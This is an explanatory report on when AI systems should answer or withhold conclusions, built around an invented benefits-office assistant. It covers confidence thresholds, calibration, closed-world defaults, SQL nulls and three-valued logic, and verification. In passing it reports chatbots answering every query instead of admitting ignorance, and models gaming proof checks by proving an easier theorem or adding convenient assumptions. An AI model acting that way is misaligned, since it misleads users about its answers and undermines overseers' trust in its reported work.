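# When an AI system should answer and when it should withhold: safe defaults and confidence thresholds

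## What the policy decides, and an example to follow

An AI system that can decline to answer questions needs a rule for conclusions it could not establish and a confidence level above which it answers. A *default-to-false policy* is a rule that, when the system produces output, treats a conclusion it could not establish as not true or withholds it. For example, a program follows this policy if it reports a bridge as safe only after finding the inspection certificate.

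The idea is older than language models. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Chow let the classifier reject an uncertain case for a fixed penalty, since a guess might bring a larger one.

Chatbots seldom decline to answer unless somebody makes them. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared several chatbots' answers about public services with official government sources. Computer Weekly reported in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* that the chatbots rarely admitted they did not know and attempted every query, even when the response was incomplete or wrong.

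### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office installs an assistant that reads an applicant's file and a programme's rules, then reports whether the applicant is eligible. The example and its numbers are invented, and the rest of the report uses the same numbers.

Some US states are rolling out chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards. If a chatbot gets someone's eligibility wrong, that person could lose essential benefits.

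Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests real models on 459 question scenarios about SNAP, the US food benefit, using marking criteria that policy experts validated. On 12 October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%. The same family can qualify in one state but not in the next, and models consistently struggled where the answer depended on a local office's own procedures. The invented assistant is somewhat weaker than Claude Opus 5 and is right in 69% of cases if it answers them all.

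### From question to output

One benefits applicant, a mother of two, has a file with three payslips and no proof of address. The assistant looks up the relevant rules, and a language model drafts the conclusion "eligible". The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes similar first steps in the UK government's chatbot, which retrieves information and then has a language model generate the response. The benefits assistant's draft is only a candidate at this stage, and nobody outside the system has seen it.

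Next the assistant checks the candidate against the evidence. The payslips establish that her income is under the limit. Nothing in the file shows whether she lives in the district, so that claim is *undetermined*, meaning the system has neither established nor refuted it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that marks this status separately. A language model splits each claim into the conditions it needs, and a second model compares each condition with the evidence and marks it supported, contradicted or missing. One contradicted critical condition refutes the claim. The claim is supported only if all its critical conditions are, so a missing condition is not treated as weak support.

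The assistant could keep checking by querying the population register, writing to the applicant, or running the model again, but each of these takes time and money. *Bounded rationality* means choosing well under limits of time, information and computation, which includes choosing when to stop thinking. An office makes this kind of choice when it limits the assistant to one register lookup per case because forty people are waiting.

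When the checking stops, the assistant gives its proposed answer a *confidence score*, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The missing proof of address lowers the mother's score to 0.74. A step called the *gate* then compares the score with a *threshold*, which the office has set at 0.8. If the score is above the threshold, the gate *releases* the answer by including it in the output. Otherwise, it *withholds* the answer by leaving it out. Since 0.74 is less than 0.8, the gate withholds "eligible".

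Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested almost exactly this pipeline on short factual questions, using the open model Qwen3-14B. The model first produces a candidate answer. The system then shows the model the question and answer again and measures how much more likely the model is to produce "True" than "False" as the next word. A curve fitted on 500 separate questions converts that margin into a probability that the answer is right. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the system gives the user the answer. Otherwise it replies "IDK" ("I don't know").

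The gate does not change the conclusion itself. Abdaljalil and colleagues separate deciding what to predict from deciding whether to predict, so the office can move its threshold without any retraining. This does not settle what the mother sees on her screen when a conclusion has not been established. If the policy treats that conclusion as not true, a missing document means she would read that she is ineligible. She would read that the office could not decide yet, or see no message, if the policy only withholds the conclusion.

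### Lack of knowledge and harm

*Abstention* means withholding an answer because the system is not sure enough of it. This is different from refusing a harmful request. If a man asks for his former wife's new address, the system should refuse even if it has the address on file and is certain of it. More evidence would allow the system to answer in the mother's case, but not in this one.

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, whether the reason is safety, privacy or ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the narrower sense. It tests models on questions without a definitive answer and treats refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright as a separate matter. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense and does not cover the refusal of harmful requests.

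Refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety can look identical on the screen, and they also overlap inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One template asks how to find the phone number for some target. The model cannot know the number if the target is fictional or otherwise unsupported, and it should not help if the target is real and sensitive. Each of these two versions is paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model can properly answer. Subtracting the model's internal activity on the answerable prompt from its activity on the refused one gives a direction for each kind of refusal.

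The two directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at their most similar layer across six models, on a scale where 1 means identical. A probe (a small classifier) trained to spot safety refusals also spotted refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance spotted safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. The overlap is still a warning that a count of refusals mixes the two kinds. An office that wants to know how often its assistant lacks knowledge has to record the reason for each refusal.

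Lack of knowledge comes in several forms too. Kirichenko and colleagues list six situations that call for abstention, and a benefits office would meet all of them:

- the file omits the number of children (underspecified context)
- the question does not make clear which programme it concerns (underspecified intent)
- the rule changed after the model's training (stale information)
- the applicant asks why the office cut a payment that it never cut (false premise)
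- the answer depends on a law that parliament has yet to pass (answer unknown)
- the applicant asks whether applying is worth the bother (subjective)

The applicant knows much of what the model doesn't, so the system can close some of these gaps by asking. On the SNAP questions, Vals AI found that models averaged 28.2% when they had to reply to a single message without web search, and 52.7% when they could hold a conversation.

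### A thousand test cases

Before opening day, the office runs the assistant on 1,000 past cases whose correct outcomes its caseworkers have already settled. For each case, the assistant proposes an answer, "eligible" or "not eligible", and gives that answer a score. The answers happen to fall into five score bands of 200 each.

| Confidence score | Proposed answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
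|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 310 | 69% |

If the assistant always answers, 310 of its 1,000 answers are wrong.

The scores in the table roughly match how often the answers are right. For example, three in four answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 are correct. This match between stated confidence and the frequency of correct answers is called *calibration*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain it with a comparison from the statistician Dawid. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days, but the forecaster may have no idea which ones. Similarly, the assistant's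 score of 0.74 for the mother of two places her in a group where about a quarter of people get a wrong answer, but the office can't tell from the score whether she is one of them.

### Four outcomes

A proposed answer is right or wrong, and the gate releases or withholds it, which makes four possible outcomes. With the threshold at 0.8 the assistant releases the top two bands, and the 1,000 cases divide like this:

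| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 360 | 330 |
| **Wrong** | 40 | 270 |

The 40 wrong answers that the assistant released are *false positives*. In statistics the phrase usually means a mistaken "yes", but here it covers any wrong answer the assistant releases, so telling an eligible man that he is not eligible is also a false positive. The 330 right answers it withheld are *false refusals*. It also withheld 270 wrong answers, as the gate is meant to do.

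Two ratios summarise the result. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the system answers, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. *Selective risk* is the share of released answers that are wrong, here 40 of 400, or 10%. Neither ratio means much without the other, and a count of right answers alone can mislead badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Counting only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, even though its selective risk was about 76%, compared with 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

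Moving the threshold in the benefits office gives the following.

| Threshold | Right, released | Wrong, released | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 690 | 310 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 630 | 170 | 60 | 140 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 510 | 90 | 180 | 220 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 360 | 40 | 330 | 270 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 190 | 10 | 500 | 300 | 20% | 5% |

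As the threshold rises down the table, false positives fall and false refusals rise at every step. This happens because the gate uses only the score, and every score band contains both right and wrong answers, so a threshold that withholds the wrong answers in a band also withholds the right ones. Each increase also loses more right answers for every wrong one it removes. A threshold of 0.5 removes 140 wrong answers and loses 60 right ones, which most offices would gladly accept. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 loses three right answers for every wrong one removed, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 loses nearly six.

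The same thing happens in real systems. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls it the fundamental trade-off, in which more selective systems can make fewer errors but answer fewer queries. Terven and colleagues measured it on 2,000 trivia questions, using a separately trained component to score the answers. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut selective risk from 16.2% to 11.3% and coverage from about 41% to 21%. When they used the model's own score instead, the same increase cut coverage from 40.2% to only two answers, both correct.

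A gate that uses no numerical score also blocks some right answers along with the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed. They released the first answer only if the model judged that they did. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

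Better scoring can let a model answer more questions with a lower error rate, which changing the threshold cannot do. Terven and colleagues compared a trained scorer with the model's own calibrated score on the same candidate answers to trivia questions. Averaged over the two thresholds, the model answered 30.9% of the questions with the trained scorer, compared with 20.2% with its own score. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, was also lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%.

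With a given score, though, the office has to pick a row of the table. The choice depends on how much worse a false positive is than a false refusal, and a formula can turn that judgement into a threshold. Both mistakes do measurable harm. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 hard questions about SNAP. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Suggestions from a nearly perfect chatbot raised that by 27 percentage points, and even a poor one, right 53 to 73% of the time, raised it by 8, so withholding good suggestions makes caseworkers less accurate. But on the easy questions, where caseworkers did best unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and an applicant reading the same wrong answer at home has less knowledge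 to check it against.

False refusals are also easier to miss. An applicant who gets a wrong answer may find out and complain. But if the assistant withholds "eligible" and the page lists no benefits under the mother's name, she will probably take that as a no and not complain. This is a *silent refusal*, one the user cannot tell apart from a negative answer or from the assistant having nothing to report.

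## Choosing what an unknown becomes

The assistant has withheld "eligible" in the case of the mother of two because nothing in her file shows where she lives. The office still has to decide what she sees, and it has four options:

- Report the claim as false. She reads "You are not eligible."
- Say nothing. The page lists the benefits that the assistant could confirm, and this one is missing.
- Report the claim as undetermined. She reads "We can't tell yet whether you are eligible, because we have no proof of your address."
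- Pass the case to a person. She reads that a caseworker will look at her file, and she waits.

The assistant has no evidence for the first message, which may be wrong. Sending nothing avoids making a claim but amounts to a silent refusal. The third message is true wherever she lives, and it tells her what to send. The office can combine it with the fourth, but caseworkers' time is limited. At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant withholds an answer in 600 of the 1,000 test cases, so staff would still handle most of them.

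Databases and logic programs commonly report an unknown as false. Under some conditions this is correct, although it sounds like the worst of the four options.

### When a missing record means no

In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised the *closed-world assumption*, under which a statement is false if it is not known to be true. People read railway timetables this way because a timetable lists every scheduled train, so if it shows no train at 14:10 on Sundays, none is scheduled. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry gives no information either way. The mother's file should be read this way, because many people who live in the district have not yet uploaded proof that they do.

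*Negation as failure* is a way for a program to apply the closed-world assumption. The program searches for a proof of a statement, and if the search ends without finding one, it concludes that the statement is false. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, handles "not" this way. Keith Clark showed in 1978 that this inference is valid if one reads every "if" in the program as "if and only if".

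Clark's condition is hard to meet. Suppose the office's program counts an applicant as a resident if she has a lease in the district or if the population register lists her there. For negation as failure to work, these must be the only two ways of being a resident. A woman living in a shelter in the district may have neither, and the program would conclude that she lives elsewhere. The facts must also be complete, and the search must finish. Naish notes in *A three-valued semantics for logic programmers* that a program can miss answers because it never terminates or hits a runtime error, and that "not p" returns a wrong answer whenever the search for p misses one.

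The closed-world assumption can even contradict the evidence it starts from. Suppose a letter in a man's file shows that he lives in either the north or the south of the city, but not which. The program can't prove "north" or "south", so it records both "not north" and "not south", which together contradict the letter.

A system's designers can declare some of its records complete and leave the rest open. The office's payment ledger is complete, so if it shows no payment to the mother in March, the office did not pay her in March. The folder of uploaded documents is not complete, so a conclusion that draws on both has to count as open.

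The choice depends on distinguishing "not shown to be true" from "shown to be false". A lease in another town would show that the mother lives outside the district, and then no further paperwork would help her. An empty folder would leave open where she lives. The scientific claim checker that Abdaljalil and colleagues built makes this distinction. A program that uses negation as failure on an incomplete file treats both cases as false, which can do damage several steps later.

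### What negation does to an unknown

The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how "and", "or" and "not" behave when a statement can be true, false or unknown. Crunchy Data's *Logical Operators*, a page of database documentation, gives the same tables for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. These are the rows that involve an unknown:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
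| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as unknown.

Now take a rule with an exclusion in it. An applicant is eligible if her income is under the limit and she lives in the district, unless another district already pays her the same benefit. In logical form:

eligible = (income under limit) and (lives in district) and not (paid elsewhere)

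The office can apply its default at either of two points. Early conversion turns each unknown fact into "false" as soon as it appears. With late conversion, the unknown is carried through the rule, and the office decides what to do with it only at the output. The mother is one case. Another is a retired bus driver who has proved his income and address, but whose payments from other districts the assistant cannot look up. A third is a shop owner who earns too much.

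| Applicant | Income under limit | Lives in district | Paid elsewhere | Early conversion | Late conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of two | true | unknown | false | not eligible | undetermined |
| Bus driver | true | true | unknown | eligible | undetermined |
| Shop owner | false | true | unknown | not eligible | not eligible |

In the bus driver's row, early conversion changes "paid elsewhere" from unknown to false. "Not" turns that false into true, so all three conditions are true and the assistant reports "eligible". An office that defaulted to false out of caution would approve a man it had not finished checking. In the mother's row, the same default rejects her. The difference comes only from where "not" appears in the rule, and real benefit rules contain many exceptions, some with exceptions of their own.

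Late conversion avoids both mistakes. "Not unknown" is unknown and "true and unknown" is unknown, so the gate receives an undetermined conclusion that it can withhold. An unknown input doesn't always make the conclusion unknown. In the shop owner's row, his income alone rules him out, so he can have his answer today without anybody looking up the missing payments.

Kleene's tables are sometimes too cautious. Suppose the office pays one supplement to people under 65 and another to people of 65 and over, and a woman's date of birth is missing. She is due a supplement whatever her age. But "under 65" and "not under 65" are both unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown, so the assistant withholds an answer it could have worked out. O'Reilly's *What's Wrong with Nulls?* criticizes SQL because some queries give results that are correct in three-valued logic but wrong in the real world. The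 office could fix this case by running the rule once for each age group and releasing the answer if both runs agree. Kleene's tables err only on the side of caution, because when they return true or false, every way of filling in the missing facts would give the same result.

A neural network can learn to delay the decision too. In *THEIA*, Li built a network with separate parts for arithmetic, order, sets and logic, and trained it on examples without programming in any of Kleene's rules. It learned all 39 rules in the test. Li found that the early parts passed on a clear signal that some input was unknown, but their output revealed no more about the final verdict than that signal did. The verdict became readable only in the logic part. THEIA is a small purpose-built system, so it is weak evidence about what a language model does when it reads an applicant's file. An office that cares about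 the order of the steps is safer writing the eligibility rule as ordinary code and using the language model only to fill in the facts, with "unknown" as a permitted value.

### Two defaults in one database

For decades, SQL has turned unknowns into a yes for some tasks and a no for others. A missing value in SQL is a *null*, and comparing anything with a null gives unknown. Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* explains that the language postpones the yes-or-no decision while it evaluates a condition, but must eventually accept or reject the row.

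A WHERE clause selects rows from a table. *Table Expressions*, part of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, states that the database keeps a row if the condition is true and discards it if the result is false or null. The mother's district is null, so she does not appear when a caseworker asks for all applicants whose district is "North", or when the caseworker asks for all applicants whose district is *not* "North". The two lists together contain fewer applicants than the office has.

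A CHECK constraint tests data before the database stores it. According to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, data satisfies the constraint if the expression is true or null, so an unknown passes. Modern SQL gives the example of a rule that two columns must add up to no more than 10. If one column is null, the database will accept 50 in the other. To require a value, a designer has to add a separate rule that the column may not be null.

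SQL evaluates every "and", "or" and "not" using three values before it converts an unknown result to true or false. Both defaults are defensible. A filter that kept unknowns would return rows nobody had asked for, and a constraint that rejected them would stop a clerk from saving a half-completed form. But someone who learns one default and assumes it applies everywhere will make mistakes.

Even late conversion can produce a surprising result. Suppose the office keeps a list of people whom other districts already pay, and a caseworker asks for every applicant who is not on it. If the list contains one blank entry, the query returns nobody. The blank could be anyone, so for each applicant not named on the list, "this person is not on the list" is unknown, and the filter drops the row. The caseworker may conclude that every applicant is already getting money elsewhere.

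Modern SQL advises programmers to choose the conversion explicitly when the standard one doesn't suit. Adding "IS TRUE" to a condition accepts only cases where the condition is true, while "IS NOT FALSE" also accepts cases where it is unknown. The benefits office should use "IS TRUE" for payments, so that they go only to people whose eligibility is established. It should use "IS NOT FALSE" for the reminder about next month's deadline, so that it also reaches people whose eligibility is unknown, because a needless letter does little harm and the mother needs to know about the deadline.

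Not everyone thinks the third value is worth the trouble. Libkin and Peterfreund report in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* that programmers often find three-valued queries unintuitive and make mistakes with them. They prove that SQL could have used only true and false, treating unknown comparisons as false, and still expressed the same queries. But this doesn't make early conversion safe for an existing rule. Under a two-valued design, the bus driver's unchecked exclusion would count as false and its negation as true, unless the programmer remembered to test for missing data. The choice depends partly on whether a team is more likely to forget that test or to misread what a query does with nulls.

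### Fail-safe defaults

Security engineers have an older argument for defaulting to "no". In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, *fail-safe defaults*, a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

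Saltzer and Schroeder favor denying access by default because people notice the resulting mistakes sooner. If a system lists who is allowed in, an error tends to lock out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, so the engineers find the fault quickly. If it lists who is forbidden, an error tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and the fault can go unnoticed for years because nothing looks wrong in normal use.

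*Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* points out that the argument for denying access by default tacitly assumes the system's purpose is to use information. If Alice is reading some files and is refused another, she still has everything she had before, so the refusal leaves her in a safe state. The assumption fails when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters rebooted to restore the connection, failed, and kept rebooting in an endless loop until the heating went off. Residents had a freezing week before people disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the heaters had also blocked manual access. In his other example, the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, denying the pilots control was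 the dangerous outcome. They tried to override the anti-stall software at 05:43:11, and nine seconds later the software, acting on faulty sensor readings, put the aircraft into its final dive.

The same test works for systems that report conclusions. For each one, ask what a wrong "false" does and who would find out.

| | Permission system | Fire alarm | Benefits decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "This user may open the file" | "There is a fire" | "This applicant is eligible" |
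| A wrong "false" | locks out an authorised user | misses a fire | rejects an eligible family |
| Who notices | the user, within minutes | perhaps nobody until people smell smoke | the family, if they know the rules |
| A wrong "true" | lets an intruder read the file | empties the building for nothing | pays somebody who is not entitled |
| Who notices | perhaps nobody | everybody, at once | an auditor, perhaps months later |

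Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning favours "false" for the permission system. It favours "true" for the fire alarm, since a false alarm brings somebody to repair the detector and a silent fault does not. A missed fire also does more harm than a false alarm. But too many false alarms would teach people to ignore the bell, so an alarm can't default to "true" at every slight uncertainty.

The benefits decision does not fit either pattern. A family that gets a wrong rejection often cannot tell it from a correct one, and a family that gets a wrong payment has little reason to report it. Neither mistake gets noticed quickly, so the 1975 argument gives the office no reason to prefer one default over the other. An output that people notice would help, such as a message that names the missing document or a referral to a caseworker.

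The fire alarm also shows that "default to false" is an incomplete policy until somebody chooses how to word the claim. If the claim is "the building is clear" instead of "there is a fire", defaulting to false sounds the alarm. The bridge program in the opening example is cautious because the claim it defaults to false is "safe". An office could apply the policy separately to "eligible" and "not eligible" and require evidence for each. The mother's file would then support neither claim, and the assistant would need a third result to report.

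### Jülich's three statuses

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes making that third output compulsory in high-stakes domains, including elections, medical triage, credit and welfare. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a *certificate*, a record of its grounds that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "undetermined", a rule Jülich summarizes as "no certificate, no verdict". The rule is inspired by L. E. J. Brouwer, a mathematician who held that a statement is neither true nor false until somebody has proved or refuted it. But Jülich's three statuses describe whether the system is entitled to assert or deny a claim, not whether the claim is true. The mother either lives in the district or doesn't, even when the assistant returns "undetermined".

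A certificate has two parts. The public part points to evidence, with its source, its date and the cases it covers. The internal part shows that the system's own calculation supports the verdict. For a system that compares a score with a threshold, Jülich replaces the single score with a range that provably contains it:

- If the bottom of the range is at or above the threshold, the system asserts the claim.
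- If the top of the range is below the threshold, it denies the claim.
- If the range straddles the threshold, it returns "undetermined".

His example is a fictional minister who may have taken bribes for oil leases. The threshold for calling the minister corrupt is 0.7. At first the only evidence is press reports and anonymous allegations, and the range is 0.42 to 0.81, so a chatbot following the rule would return "undetermined". An ordinary system might reduce the same evidence to a single score of 0.73 and answer that the minister is probably corrupt. Then a congressional committee publishes a report based on sworn testimony and subpoenaed documents. The range narrows to 0.76 to 0.84, and the chatbot may assert the claim. If the report had cleared the minister, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29, and the chatbot would have denied the claim. More computation on the same evidence can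 only narrow the range, so it can settle an undetermined verdict but can't reverse a settled one, though new evidence can.

The rule for denial again confuses "not shown to be true" with "shown to be false". A range from 0.60 to 0.65 lies wholly below 0.7, so the system would deny the claim, even though moderate support does not refute it. An office that used the scheme would do better to set a second, much lower threshold for denial, or to score "not eligible" as a separate claim.

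When the system returns "undetermined" it must also give a reason, and Jülich lists four kinds. In the benefits office they would look like this:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The file has sources, but they don't settle where the applicant lives |
| Scope | The assistant cannot verify that a document belongs to this applicant |
| Model | The range of the score straddles the threshold |
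| Computation | The assistant used up its one register lookup |

Each reason calls for a different response. Another document would resolve the first, while the last needs only more time. Jülich proposes that the system show users the reason and count how often each one occurs, so that auditors can spot a system that keeps running out of budget. American lenders already do something similar when they give standard reasons for turning down a loan.

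He supports the third status with a short lemma about interfaces that have only two outputs. Suppose a system answers yes or no in every case within its scope and backs every answer with a certificate that passes a sound check. Then running the system, checking the certificate and reading off the answer is a procedure that settles every case. So if no such procedure exists for some of the cases, a system limited to yes and no must sometimes answer without a valid certificate. The mother's file is one of those cases, because her address can't be worked out from three payslips.

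Jülich calls the lemma elementary, but it rules out promising everyone an answer with solid grounds while the files remain incomplete. An office that has made this promise has to narrow the range of cases it covers, collect more evidence, spend more on checking, or add a third output. The lemma does not prove that a system ought to have certificates, and anyone content with a calibrated score and a 10% error rate can accept it without changing anything.

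The same list shows how much control the operator keeps. Jülich insists that "undetermined" is compulsory and not a way to trade coverage against errors. But it is compulsory only once somebody has fixed the scope, the computing budget, the standard of evidence and the threshold, and he acknowledges that a vendor could adjust these to produce more or fewer abstentions. He therefore wants outsiders to be able to audit the settings and any changes to them.

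In practice, strict bounds on a large language model's output are also so wide that they would rarely settle anything. Jülich suggests using statistical substitutes, or a small verified component that checks the model's claims before they reach the user. With a statistical substitute, the scheme is closer to an ordinary gate with a threshold, and it mainly adds the reasons, the inspectable evidence and the separate standard for saying no.

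### When somebody needs a yes or no

The obvious objection to a third status is that decisions often allow only two outcomes. The office's payment software either sends money on Friday or does not. A car's braking system must either brake or carry on, and Jülich accepts that such systems leave little time to construct certificates. The mother has rent to pay and needs more from the website than an explanation of the limits of its evidence.

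The complaint is right about actions but has less force against conclusions, because a program can act on an unknown without recording it as a fact. Suppose the payment software pays only applicants whose status is "eligible". The mother gets no money on Friday, as if the assistant had rejected her, but her status remains "undetermined", so the assistant can resume the case when her lease arrives. Now suppose the assistant had stored "not eligible" because the payment software accepts only two values. The office also runs a hardship fund for people who are not eligible for the main benefit. The fund's software would read her record and offer her a grant, even though nobody had determined that she was ineligible. This is the bus driver's problem again, but across two programs whose developers may never have met. Each program that needs a yes or no should therefore do its own conversion when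 it acts and leave the stored status unchanged.

Some older software can record only yes or no, and nobody is going to rebuild it. The office can then keep undetermined cases out of that software and send them to a caseworker, who decides yes or no. This works as long as there are enough caseworkers. If there aren't, the cases wait, and for a family without money, a long enough wait has the same effect as a rejection.

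Users are harder to satisfy. Jülich argues that in high-stakes matters unwarranted confidence often does more harm than restraint, so frequent abstention can be a good sign. He concedes that people who keep hearing "undetermined" may go back to a fluent chatbot that answers everything, in which case the careful system has not protected them. The wording of the message probably matters a great deal. "We need a document that shows your address, such as a lease" is also an abstention, but it gives the mother a next step she can take that afternoon.

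People in shelters, people who have just moved and people who sublet without a contract are less likely to have proof of address, so they will also get "undetermined" more often than homeowners with the same income. Jülich warns that abstention can worsen existing injustice if it leads to delay or extra scrutiny for groups that the data describe badly. He recommends tracking abstention rates for each group and guaranteeing everyone timely access to a person who can decide their case.

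## Checking a conclusion before release

The benefits assistant can check a draft answer by running a program that tests it against exact rules, comparing it with documents, or asking a second model to judge it. Each method verifies something different, and any of them can fail.

### Proof checkers and test suites

A *proof checker* is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a language exact enough for a computer to follow. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that uses a proof checker called Lean to check proofs written by a language model. A proof passes only if Lean reports no errors and the file contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The check is separate from the model because the model sometimes reaches its step limit or stops early and returns an unfinished proof.

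Lean certifies only the theorem stated in the file, which may not be the intended one. A model could prove an easier statement or add a convenient assumption. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) guards against this with a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy and limits which assumptions the proof may use. A reviewer model still has to judge whether the system misunderstood the problem or gamed the task.

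In the benefits office, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is the eligibility rule written as code. The code can verify that "eligible" follows from the facts it receives. If the language model has misread a weekly wage as a monthly one, the code will produce the wrong answer without reporting an error.

A *test suite* checks an answer against a set of examples, so passing shows only that the answer holds for those examples. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a problem that asked for every remainder a formula can leave when divided by 32, as n runs through the positive integers. The model Qwen 35B listed seven. The system then computed the formula for n = 1 to 50 and added four more. In the next round, the verifier computed the same 50 cases, found the same 11 remainders and passed the answer. But n = 51 leaves a remainder of 28, which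 was not on the list, and the full answer has 16 remainders. The second check could not find the missing remainders because it tested the same values of n as the correction.

### Comparing a claim with documents

Most facts about an applicant come from documents, and no exact test can tell whether a letter from a landlord shows where somebody lives. The scientific claim checker that Abdaljalil and colleagues built handles this kind of evidence. It would treat the mother of two's file as follows, with invented scores:

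1. A language model splits the claim "she is eligible" into conditions and marks the critical ones. Here they are "her income is under the limit" and "she lives in the district", and both are critical.
2. A smaller model, trained to compare pairs of sentences, takes each condition with each sentence of evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it.
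3. For each condition, the system keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score. Her payslips give the income condition 0.95 for support and 0.02 for contradiction. Nothing in the file mentions an address, so the residence condition gets 0.04 and 0.03.
4. Fixed cut-offs turn these scores into "supported", "contradicted" or "missing". If both scores pass their cut-offs, the condition counts as contradicted.
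5. The system combines the results into a verdict, which here is "not enough information".
6. The system subtracts contradiction from support, which gives margins of 0.93 for income and 0.01 for residence. The confidence score is the largest margin among the critical conditions, ignoring any minus sign, so it is 0.93.
7. The gate compares this score with its threshold.

Her file scores 0.93 because of her income, although the doubt is about her address. This does little harm when the verdict is "not enough information". But for yes-or-no questions, the method uses a looser rule and answers "yes" if at least one critical condition is supported and none is contradicted. The system would then tell her she is eligible, with a score well above the office's threshold of 0.8. Abdaljalil and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the smallest margin. It would score her file at 0.01 and withhold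 the answer, which suits a benefit that requires every condition to hold.

They also point out that a margin near zero can mean either no evidence or conflicting evidence. An applicant with an empty folder and an applicant with leases in two different towns would both score about zero for residence. The office should ask the first for a document and ask the second which lease is current, so it needs to keep the two original scores as well as the margin.

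Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method with six language models on two sets of questions. SciFact contains scientific claims paired with evidence, and PubMedQA contains biomedical questions paired with paper abstracts. On SciFact, the error rate was about 60% when the system answered everything and about 50% when it withheld the least confident fifth. On PubMedQA, withholding that fifth raised the error rate slightly for all six models, from 44% to 46% for the best one. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that errors fell much further, often by half, when the system answered even fewer questions.

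The SciFact result is weaker than it looks. When the researchers switched off the comparison with evidence, the system always defaulted to "not enough information" and scored 100%, so that must have been the correct label for every claim in the test. The full method was correct on about 40% of the claims, so it must have wrongly labelled the other 60% as supported or refuted. The test also can't show whether the method recognises a claim that the evidence supports.

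Splitting claims into conditions didn't improve accuracy either. On PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large both scored 55% when the system checked each question whole, compared with 35% and 37.5% when it split them. But splitting shows which condition lacks evidence, which the office needs to know to ask the mother for proof of address. The results support using the method to find missing documents more than to decide who is eligible.

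Checking a conclusion against documents cannot establish that the documents are genuine or up to date. For example, a forged lease supports the conclusion "she lives in the district" as well as a real one does.

### A second model as judge

A second model can judge almost anything, including whether the first model misread a payslip, but its approval is only evidence that the conclusion is right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, points out that when a verifier fails to refute a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made didn't work. If the model that wrote the claim and the model that checks it share a mistaken belief, the second model will miss the resulting error.

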